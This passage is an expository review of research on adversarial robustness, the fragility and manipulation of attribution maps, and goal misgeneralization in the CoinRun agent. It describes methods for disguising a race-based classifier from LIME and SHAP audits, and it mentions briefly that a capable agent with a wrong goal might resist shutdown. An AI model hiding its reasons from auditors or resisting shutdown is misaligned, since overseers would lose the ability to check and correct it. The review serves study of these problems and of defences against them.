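Why should robustness make gradients look like the input? Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from a linear classifier, which computes the score $\langle x, z\rangle$ for an image $x$ and fixed weights $z$, and picks the class from the sign. The gradient of the score with respect to $x$ is $z$. To change the class, an attacker has to bring the score to zero. Moving the image a distance $t$ directly along or against $z$ changes the score by $t\|z\|$, and no other direction changes it faster. The distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is therefore

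$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For an image with two pixels, $x = (3, 4)$, and weights $z = (1, 0)$, the distance is 3. With $z = (3, 4)$, the gradient points the same way as the image and the distance is 5, the largest possible. So for a given image, a more robust linear classifier has a gradient that looks more like the image.

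The link weakens when the classifier adds a constant $b$ to its score. The distance becomes $|\langle x, z\rangle + b|/\|z\|$, which can be large because of $b$ even when the gradient looks nothing like the image. A linear classifier also has the same gradient for every image, so the linear case cannot explain why the gradient for a photograph of a particular dog shows that dog.

A typical neural network is linear only within each of many small regions of the space of images, and each region has its own gradient and constant. With more than two classes, the nearest boundary also depends on the difference between two class scores, but the usual picture shows the gradient of only one score.

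Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness on digits and ImageNet. On both, the more robust networks had gradients that aligned better with the images on average, although the effect levelled off on digits. Within a single network, an image's distance to the decision boundary was closely related to its alignment for digits, but there was no visible relation for ImageNet photographs. The linear account thus describes differences between ImageNet networks better than differences between images within one network.

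### The direction of the boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, study the direction of the boundary instead of its distance. For a linear classifier, the gradient is always normal (at right angles) to the boundary, so it shows which combination of pixels separates the two classes. In a network, the nearest boundary may lie in a different linear region from the image. The gradient at the image can then be normal to a straight extension of a boundary, when the actual boundary bends away from that extension.

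This matters less if the gradient changes slowly. Suppose that near $x$ the gradient $g$ changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, and that the nearest boundary point $x'$ lies in this neighbourhood. If $n$ is the normal there, then

$$\|n - g(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|.$$

A robust classifier has a smoother gradient, so $\lambda$ is smaller, but its boundary is also further away. The bound gets tighter only if $\lambda$ falls by more than the distance rises. On ImageNet photographs, the average difference between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest boundary that attacks could find was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for a robust one. Part of this drop could come from the robust network having shorter gradients, since the difference depends on their length as well as their direction.

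This explains why a robust network's gradient is a better guide to its nearby decisions, but not why the direction normal to the decision boundary should look like a dog.

### Sensitivity to realistic changes

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation based on off-manifold robustness. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and realistic images occupy only a thin curved surface, or manifold, among them. Some small changes to a photograph, such as making an ear slightly longer, keep it on this surface, but most, such as adding faint random speckle, move it off. A classifier is off-manifold robust if changes that move an image off the surface affect its output relatively little.

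For small changes, this is the same thing as having a gradient that points along the surface. If $u$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel, the output $f$ changes by about $\nabla f \cdot u$. The average of the square of this change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. For only the part of the noise that leads off the surface, it is $\sigma^2\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2$, where $\nabla^{\text{off}} f$ is the part of the gradient that points off the surface. The ratio of the two is

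$$\frac{\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

If this ratio is close to zero, the classifier is off-manifold robust and nearly all of its gradient points towards other realistic images.

Adversarial training does not distinguish between realistic and unrealistic changes to an image, so it is not obvious why it would produce this result. Srinivas and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to prove, that the result comes from training for both robustness and accuracy. A classifier needs to respond to some realistic changes to tell the classes apart. Responding to unrealistic ones doesn't help it label the training photographs, so training can remove that sensitivity with little loss of accuracy.

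The experiments fit this explanation. Stronger robustness training first made CIFAR-10 classifiers less sensitive to unrealistic (off-manifold) changes, while their sensitivity to realistic changes stayed about the same. Even stronger training also reduced sensitivity to realistic changes, and accuracy dropped steeply. The researchers measured how natural the gradients looked by comparing them with the directions in which a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, would change an image to make it more typical of the data. The similarity peaked at an intermediate level of robustness and then declined, so making a classifier more robust does not always make its gradients clearer.

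The theory also separates signal, which helps to predict the label, from distractor, which doesn't. If photographs of cats and dogs have the same mix of backgrounds, the background is a distractor, and the gradient of the best possible classifier is zero there. A metal marker that predicts disease in a set of X-rays would be signal, and the gradient of the best possible classifier for those X-rays would highlight it.

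### Does tidying the gradients make a classifier robust?

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, added a penalty for large input gradients to the training loss, a method called gradient regularisation. Its simplest form is

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2.$$

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) bases this method on the hypothesis that smoother gradients with fewer extreme values should be both easier to interpret and harder to exploit. The resulting networks withstood adversarial examples made for other models better than the alternatives did. When attacks made for the regularised networks succeeded, people judged the resulting mistakes more reasonable.

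This does not show that clear gradients cause robustness. A small change $\delta$ to the input raises the loss by about $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$, so shrinking the gradient limits how much an attacker can raise the loss, whether or not the gradient looks clear.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, came closer to isolating the appearance of the gradient. They rewarded a network for pointing its gradients in a chosen direction, regardless of their length, and trained it only on unperturbed images. In one version, the gradient for each class had to point from the current image towards a single, arbitrarily chosen training image of that class. In another, a diffusion model supplied the direction. For one network design on CIFAR-10, the results were:

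| Training | No attack | Attack of length 0.5 | Attack of 8 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, length 0.5 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, 8 per pixel | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Shaping the gradients thus gave much of the benefit of adversarial training without any adversarial examples, though it reduced accuracy more. For a vision transformer, another network design, the diffusion version was more accurate than adversarial training both under attacks of length 0.5 (61.02% versus 42.99%) and without an attack. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that using attribution maps to guide training improved robustness, and that finer maps improved it more.

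The second row of the table makes it doubtful that aligned gradients produce robustness because they resemble human perception. The direction towards one arbitrary photograph of a ship only crudely captures what makes something a ship, but training with such directions still raised accuracy under attack from zero to 46.63%. These directions change smoothly from one image to the next, so a network that learns to match them may also become smoother, which could explain much of its robustness. Ganz and colleagues also judged by eye whether the trained networks had aligned gradients. Their results show that a training method aimed at the gradients can produce robustness, but they don't show that resemblance to human perception is the cause.

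### Robust models and human vision

Recent work suggests that adversarially trained models resemble human vision only to a limited extent. Tsipras and colleagues thought adversarial training brings models closer to human vision because it makes them ignore small changes that people also ignore, but two visual systems can share that insensitivity and differ in most other ways.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main ways natural images vary with the main ways images vary within a class assigned by a network. The overlap was no better than chance for ordinary networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones. This does not contradict the clear gradients, because researchers compute those at real photographs, while the comparison covers every image the network would assign to the class, including images a person would not recognize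 as anything.

The answer also depends on which part of vision researchers compare. *MAME* (2025) used metamers, physically different images that look the same to an observer. It found that models matched people well on higher-level image features, in line with earlier studies of robust networks, but not in low-level processing. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used a large comparison to test whether more human-like vision models are harder to attack, and concluded that different kinds of human likeness play different roles. A single score for human likeness would therefore predict robustness poorly.

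*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation, which usually raise accuracy, all lowered agreement with human perception. This would make sense if some of the extra accuracy came from patterns that people do not use, but the study did not test adversarial robustness.

### When a clear gradient helps

A gradient is legible if people can recognise something in it, and faithful if it accurately describes how the classifier responds to changes in the pixels. For very small changes, every correctly computed gradient is faithful, including the noisy gradient of an ordinary classifier, which is sensitive to scattered pixels. Adversarial training makes gradients clearer by producing a different classifier, so a clear gradient from a robust network does not explain the ordinary network that a hospital may already be using.

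Over larger changes to the image, the gradients of robust networks are more faithful. If the gradient stays nearly the same all the way to the decision boundary, it describes more than the immediate surroundings of the image. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest this advantage, though their main test of explanation quality measured how much of each attribution map fell inside a box drawn around the object, rather than faithfulness. For the plain gradient, the share was 47% in the ordinary network and 60% in the robust one, while another measure of overlap with the box was 0.33 in both. Maps score well on this test when they highlight the object, so a faithful map would score badly if the classifier relied on the background.

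Human likeness in general does not seem to make a model easier to interpret either. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six large vision models and found almost no correlation (0.14) between one measure of interpretability and how much the model and people attend to the same parts of an image. With only six models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence of no relation.

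Clear gradients do not guarantee a good classifier. The robust network that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate recognisable images of a thousand ImageNet classes labelled only 45% of photographs correctly. Adversarial training also mainly discourages classifiers from using patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. A robust classifier can still use a metal marker on an X-ray, because the marker is too large and bright for a small perturbation to remove.

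Clear gradients can make it easier to spot when a classifier relies on an image's background. When Santurkar and colleagues used some of their robust classifiers to turn images of horses into zebras, the procedure failed to change the animals properly, and they traced the problem to the classifiers' reliance on the background. With an ordinary classifier, the same procedure would probably have added uninterpretable noise.

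## Explanations that change while the prediction stays the same

Freiesleben and Grote allow the robustness target to be an explanation instead of accuracy. Suppose a pathologist uses an attribution map to decide where to take a biopsy. If an invisible change to the image moves the map's bright region to another part of the tissue, an unchanged "malignant" label doesn't help much with that decision.

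### Redrawing an attribution map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for such changes. For a network with fixed weights, an image $x$ and its attribution map $I(x)$, they looked for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ and an unchanged predicted label},$$

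where $D$ measures how different two maps are. The search resembles projected gradient descent, except that each step increases the difference between the maps instead of the loss. One version of $D$ rewards lowering the scores of the most important pixels, and another rewards moving the map's centre of mass. A third concentrates the map on a chosen region. With ε = 8, it moved the map of a correctly labelled trailer truck to a cloud above the truck.

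They tested 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and three kinds of map (plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT). They compared maps by the rank correlation between all the pixel scores and by the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. Even random changes of 8 grey levels reduced the average overlap to below 30% for all three kinds, and the deliberate attacks reduced it much further. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference image, were the hardest to attack.

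The maps are more stable under random noise than the overlap figure makes them look. An image of this size has about 50,000 pixels, so two random sets of 1,000 would share only about 20. The noise also left the overall shape of the maps much the same, whereas the attacks visibly moved them.

Explanations based on training images were fragile too. In a test on a classifier of roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five after an attack with ε = 8. In one case, the network became more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, but the training images given as the explanation changed from sunflowers to roses.

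### The curvature account

A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a score of the form $S = g(w \cdot x)$. But the gradient of this score always points along $w$, so a perturbation multiplies every pixel's importance by the same factor and leaves the normalised map unchanged. The normalised map changes only if the perturbation changes the gradient's direction.

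An image with two pixels shows how this can happen. Let the score be the larger of the two pixel values, $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The line in the sketch joins all images with a score of 1, and the arrows are gradients of the score.

```
pixel 2
   |
   |              ^
1  |--------------B+
   |               A-->
   |               |
   |               |
   +---------------+-------- pixel 1
   0               1
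```

Image A is (1.00, 0.99) and image B is (0.99, 1.00). They differ by 0.01 per pixel, and both score exactly 1. The gradient is (1, 0) at A, so the map assigns all the importance to pixel 1. The gradient is (0, 1) at B, so the map assigns all of it to pixel 2.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues generalised this account in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019). The images that share an output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, an attacker can move an image along it to change the gradient's direction without changing the output.

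The corner in the sketch comes from a component that most image networks use, the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. (The score above equals $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$.) A smooth substitute is the softplus function,

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big),$$

which approaches the ReLU as β grows. If $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ with the same output

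$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p,p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, $d$ is the distance along the surface and $C$ depends on the network's weights. A smaller β therefore limits how far the gradient can turn. In the two-pixel example with β = 1, the gradients at A and B become about (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502).

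Their attack went further than the earlier ones by aiming for a specific map. It minimised the distance between the image's map and a target map, plus a penalty for changing the network's output. They could give a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, or make the map display a sentence announcing the manipulation. This worked for six attribution methods, each tested on 100 images. The predicted class never changed, and the output probabilities typically moved by about 0.001.

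Smoothing reversed much of the manipulation's effect on the maps. The original network still makes the prediction, but the engineer computes the map from a copy that uses softplus with β around 1 in place of ReLU. The maps of manipulated images then looked like the original maps again, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps worked less well. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, gave similar protection but took 10 to 50 times as much computation. The bound covers only gradients, so the evidence for the other methods is experimental.

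### Changing the model to hide its reasons

A developer who controls the model can change its explanations without altering the input. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) studied two popular methods for explaining decisions about records such as loan applications. Both make many altered copies of a record, run the model on each copy, and fit a simple model to the outputs. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation.

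The altered copies are often unlike any real record. An applicant might end up aged 20 with 30 years in the same job. No real decision depends on the model's outputs for such records, so a dishonest developer can choose them freely. Those outputs largely determine the explanation.

Slack and colleagues built classifiers that decided real cases purely by race or gender but used a harmless feature for unrealistic inputs. The table shows how often the explanation ranked the harmless feature first instead of the sensitive one, and how often the disguised classifier matched the openly biased one's decision on real held-out cases. The data cover reoffending (COMPAS), local crime rates and German credit applications.

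| Data | LIME misled | Decisions kept | SHAP misled | Decisions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The disguise was nearly perfect against LIME, but it changed up to a quarter of the real decisions against SHAP, so "the same predictions with different reasons" describes the SHAP result only loosely.

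A developer can also change a model's gradient maps without changing its outputs on realistic data. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that the developer can freely choose how the output changes when an input moves off the surface formed by such data, and the directions that leave this surface account for most of the gradient's components.

One proposed safeguard is to query a model only with the kinds of inputs it was trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a set of interventions, and training must have covered the altered inputs those interventions produce. This protects against a model accidentally producing nonsense on unfamiliar inputs, but it would not stop a developer from deliberately training the model to behave well on them.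 An auditor could catch the classifiers of Slack and colleagues more simply, by using the explanation to predict the model's decisions on real records, because a harmless feature uncorrelated with race would predict those decisions badly.

### Maps that stay the same when they should change

In all these cases an explanation changed too easily. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found explanations that changed too little. They replaced the weights of a trained ImageNet network with random numbers, one block at a time, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

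The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which combines the activations of a late layer according to their gradients. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however many blocks were randomized. Maps from integrated gradients were in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomized, although the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. Integrated gradients multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the map partly reproduces the image. The formula that DeGrave and colleagues used for chest X-rays has a similar factor, which is another reason their marker swaps mattered.

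In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of them. These networks had not learned how the digits relate to their true labels, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures that looked much like some of the maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the images. When a picture contains only one object, maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. The paper instead used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object and gave clearly different maps for a random network. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks, but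 if it fails on a given kind of image, we can't use its maps to learn what the network learned from such images.

Guided Backpropagation was also among the six methods that Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated. Replacing a network's weights could therefore leave the method's explanations unchanged, while an invisible change to the input could still alter them.

### When an explanation should be stable

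Stability alone is easy to achieve. A method that returns the same map for every image is perfectly stable, just as a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust by Tibo and colleagues' definition.

*ExSum* (2022) gives a case where a stable explanation would be wrong. A decision tree checks whether a feature is above or below 3 and then uses different features on each side. Two inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 are almost identical, but the tree processes them differently, so a correct explanation must differ too. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) concludes more generally that we should demand robust scores only when the model is robust.

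On this view, the gradient maps in the attacks were accurate. Ghorbani and colleagues also say that each map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at its own input, and they attribute the fragility to the network. The pathologist still has a problem, because the network's sensitivity is a poor guide to where the tumour is. *ExSum* adds that erratic models are harder to understand because their explanations do not generalise from one input to the next.

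How much stability and faithfulness conflict depends on the size of the changes that the explanation is supposed to describe. A standard measure of unfaithfulness, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), is

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\phi$ is the vector of importance scores and $I$ is a random change to the input. It is low when the scores predict how the output responds.

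We can compare the plain and smoothed gradients on image A from the sketch by changing one pixel at a time, up or down. For changes of 0.005, the plain gradient (1, 0) predicts the response perfectly, and the smoothed gradient (0.502, 0.498) does not. For changes of 0.5, the plain gradient has an infidelity of 0.120 and the smoothed one only 0.060. Raising pixel 2 by 0.5 increases the score to 1.49, but the plain gradient predicts no change. Smoothing makes the explanation less accurate about tiny changes, which may not interest anyone, and more accurate about larger ones. This is consistent with *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which reports that smoothing an attribution makes it less sensitive and, under certain conditions, no less faithful.

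*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats the trade-off between robustness and faithfulness as unavoidable and argues that the right balance depends on the task. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. This is plausible when the instability comes from the explanation method, such as LIME's random sampling. It is less plausible when the instability comes from the model, because an explanation that hides a real discontinuity in the model would look more robust than one that shows it.

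### What a test has to hold fixed

A fair test of an explanation method has to keep the model's behaviour constant, but that behaviour can change even when an image looks the same to a person. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to an image, and the classifier mislabelled about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it mislabelled 85%. Comparing explanation maps across such copies therefore mostly tests the classifier rather than the explanation method.

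Kiourti and colleagues propose comparing maps only between inputs that are close together, have the same predicted class, and have nearly the same score $F_y$ for that class:

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho.$$

This improves the test but isn't enough, because images A and B meet every condition and their gradients still differ for a good reason. The test also has to check how the model responds to further changes around each input. If those responses match but the explanations differ, the explanation method is at fault. The 2019 infidelity paper supports this with a theorem: when an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its worst infidelity near the input has a lower bound that grows with the gap between the two sensitivities. Some of the metrics in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) partly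 account for the model's response by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal representation or output.

The attribution method has to stay fixed as well. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much the maps of three chest X-ray networks changed during fine-tuning. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after. The score is the overlap between the highlighted regions, where 1 means no change:

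| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network according to one method and DenseNet201 according to the other, so a vendor could choose the method that makes its product look more stable. The low scores for ResNet50V2 are harder to interpret because fine-tuning changed the weights, and a network can reach the same correct answer for different reasons, in which case its maps should change.

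### Remedies

Smoothing changes the explanation without changing the model. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tested another smoothing method, MeTFA, on images and text. MeTFA slightly lowered some explanations' scores on the usual tests of faithfulness but raised them on tests that also perturb the input.

Other researchers change the model so that its explanations vary less. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) adds a penalty on the second derivatives to the training loss, which directly flattens the curved surfaces. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains vision transformers to give consistent attributions when an image is flipped. The stability score rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for one model and from 0.15 to 0.23 for a larger one, while accuracy fell slightly. Changing the model avoids the conflict with faithfulness but, like adversarial training,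 does not help explain a model already in use.

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, instead ask for explanations that remain correct when the data shift. Suppose two features are perfectly correlated, and a model uses only the second. An explanation that mentions only the first predicts every decision correctly, until the model meets data in which the features come apart. Their method, ROPE, looks for the simple model $E$ that best matches the black box $B$ under the worst shift in a set $\Delta$:

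$$\min_{E}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\, \ell\big(E(x+\delta),\, B(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

This is adversarial training with the black box's output in place of the correct label. The set $\Delta$ contains shifts that change a few features by a limited amount. If the black box behaves differently at $x+\delta$, $E$ must too, so the formula doesn't reward an explanation for staying the same.

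Lakkaraju and colleagues built explanations of a neural network from bail records in one state and tested them on records from another. An explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which it makes the same prediction as the network.

| Explanation | First state | Second state | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 | 19.0% |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.66 | 13.2% |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 | 0.59 | 3.3% |
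| ROPE, several sets of rules | 0.82 | 0.77 | 6.1% |

The single logistic regression has the smallest drop but matches the network worst in both states, so judging by the drop alone would favor the wrong method. The sets of rules are better than LIME and SHAP on every measure. In another test the black box was itself a logistic regression, so the researchers could compare its coefficients with the explanation's. ROPE's coefficients were off by 2.69, compared with 4.37 for LIME and 4.28 for SHAP. This comparison is stronger evidence than fidelity, because an explanation can match every prediction and still be based on the wrong feature.

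### Language models

Attribution maps for text score words instead of pixels. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, scored each word by removing it and measuring how much the model's confidence in its original answer fell. They then added typos, deleted or reordered words, or paraphrased the text, and counted how often the highest-scoring word changed. The last column covers only cases where the model's answer stayed the same.

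| Model | Parameters | All cases | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14 billion | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 8.3% | 7.5% |

The four larger models date from 2024 and generate text, while BERT and RoBERTa are older and only encode it. Since every generative model in the study is also at least 50 times larger than these two, we can't tell whether the design or the size matters more.

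There are also reasons to doubt that lower numbers mean better explanations. If a model is almost certain of its answer, removing any single word hardly changes its confidence, so the scores are all close to zero. Zhang and colleagues break exact ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost word, so a very confident model could look stable because its explanation contains no information. Checking that the answer stayed the same does not rule this out. Some changes are also correct, because the top word itself was deleted. In the word-deletion test, the top word changed in 19.8% of cases for the generative models. The researchers deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the words at random, so they would have deleted the top word in up to about 12% of cases.

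*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes another way stable explanations can mislead. When a prompt contains redundant text, attention scores and perturbation-based scores rank its parts consistently but split the importance between the redundant passages. A reader would then underestimate how much the model relies on the information those passages share.

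Correlated inputs can also make explanations differ between models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features in a correlated pair, in which case their faithful rankings must differ. In a preliminary test on a small language model, fine-tuning with five random seeds made the order of importance unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests whether an open model's attributions can stand in for those of a closed one, running every model five times on 3,270 prompts. Random variation between runs explained almost none of the disagreement between models. An explanation taken from an open model may therefore be stable across runs and still not describe the closed model.

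## The CoinRun agent: keeping a skill while pursuing the wrong goal

The robustness target can also be the goal a system pursues. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In new surroundings, an agent may keep its skills but use them to pursue a goal its designers did not want. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game.

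### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava. A program generates the layout of each level at random, so with enough levels the agent cannot succeed by memorising routes. The coin is always at the far right, next to a wall, and is the only source of reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels, then moved the coin to a random place in each test level. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end, but generally ran past the coin. In training, reaching the end had always meant reaching the coin, so the agent earned the same reward whichever goal it pursued.

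Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline that only moved or jumped to the right at random. The baseline did this well because the coin is often in the way. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding hazards. In one level, with the coin in plain view behind it, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

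Langosco and colleagues scored their agents differently, by how often an agent reached the end without the coin. They compared this with how often it would have missed an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end missed the coin slightly less often than that, so the coin probably had some influence on it.

In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the modifier is the coin's position. The agent is robust to this change if the target is getting through a level alive, but not if the target is collecting the coin.

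### Robust capabilities and robust goals

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed treating these as two dimensions of robustness, an idea Mikulik developed with his co-authors on *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Capability robustness means that a system stays competent in new situations. Goal robustness, which he called alignment, means that it still pursues the intended objective there. He linked the distinction to Paul Christiano's earlier one between benign failures, where a system stops working properly, and malign failures, where it competently does the wrong thing. Goal misgeneralisation is now the standard name for a failure of goal robustness in a system that remains capable.

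On this view, more robustness is not always better. If an agent has the wrong goal, its designers may prefer it to become confused in new situations, because an agent that stays capable might, for example, resist being shut down. However, *2-D Robustness* offers no way to measure the two dimensions.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test. Let $\tau$ be the sequence of states and actions that an agent produces. They compare its probability under a mixture of goal-directed agents, one for each possible reward function $R$, with its probability under a mixture of simple fixed policies $d$, which they call devices:

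$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The $\eta$ terms are prior probabilities. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

They tried this on paths they had constructed in a 20 by 20 grid. For paths to the goal's former location, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture, so the agent mixture fit them far better. For mostly random paths, the figures were 72 and 69. The test classified both kinds of path correctly, but it needs a prior over every goal the agent might have, which is impractical for a game like CoinRun.

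Goal misgeneralisation resembles the shortcuts of the chest X-ray classifiers, but an agent acts over many steps, so an observer can see it keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal. Skills and goals are much harder to separate in a classifier that outputs one label.

### How many moved coins are enough

Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more levels helped further. Small changes in position can also be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them throughout the level.

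Other games need more variety in training. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept relying on the location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few levels with the coin out of place may not be enough to teach an agent the right goal. Suppose the most an agent can earn in any level is 1, and the coin is out of place in a share $\alpha$ of the levels. An agent that ignores the coin then earns at most $\alpha$ less than the best possible average. If $\alpha$ is 0.02, training that stops within 0.02 of that best average may produce this agent. In their experiments with three simple grid games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share of levels that distinguished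 it from the right one reached about 10% in two games and about 1% in the third.

Their remedy is a form of worst-case training. The regret of an agent $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best achievable return and the agent's own return $V$, and training minimises the largest regret:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \left[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\right].$$

Subtracting the best achievable return stops training from concentrating on levels no agent could solve. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret on levels where the coin is out of place, so the method selects those levels more often.

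In a game where cheese was usually in the corner, every version of this method learned the right goal when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The strongest version, which calculated the best achievable return exactly, worked in all three games at every non-zero share of unusual levels tested, down to 0.001%. Estimating that return from experience is less reliable, and one version that did this performed worse than ordinary training in a game about collecting keys to open chests. All of these methods need a correct reward in the unusual levels, so the designers still have to know what they want the agent to do there.

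Armstrong and colleagues' program compared images from new levels, without any reward information, with the training data and produced two candidate goals, roughly "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". After a person chose the first goal and the agent trained on it, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, which required no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

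### Looking inside the agent

Before these experiments, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had examined a CoinRun agent, a convolutional network that failed about one ordinary level in 200. Like the agent of Langosco and colleagues, it had two outputs. The actor chooses the next action, and the critic estimates how likely the agent is to finish the level. Training uses the critic to improve the actor, but the critic does not choose actions.

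They looked for internal features that affected the critic:

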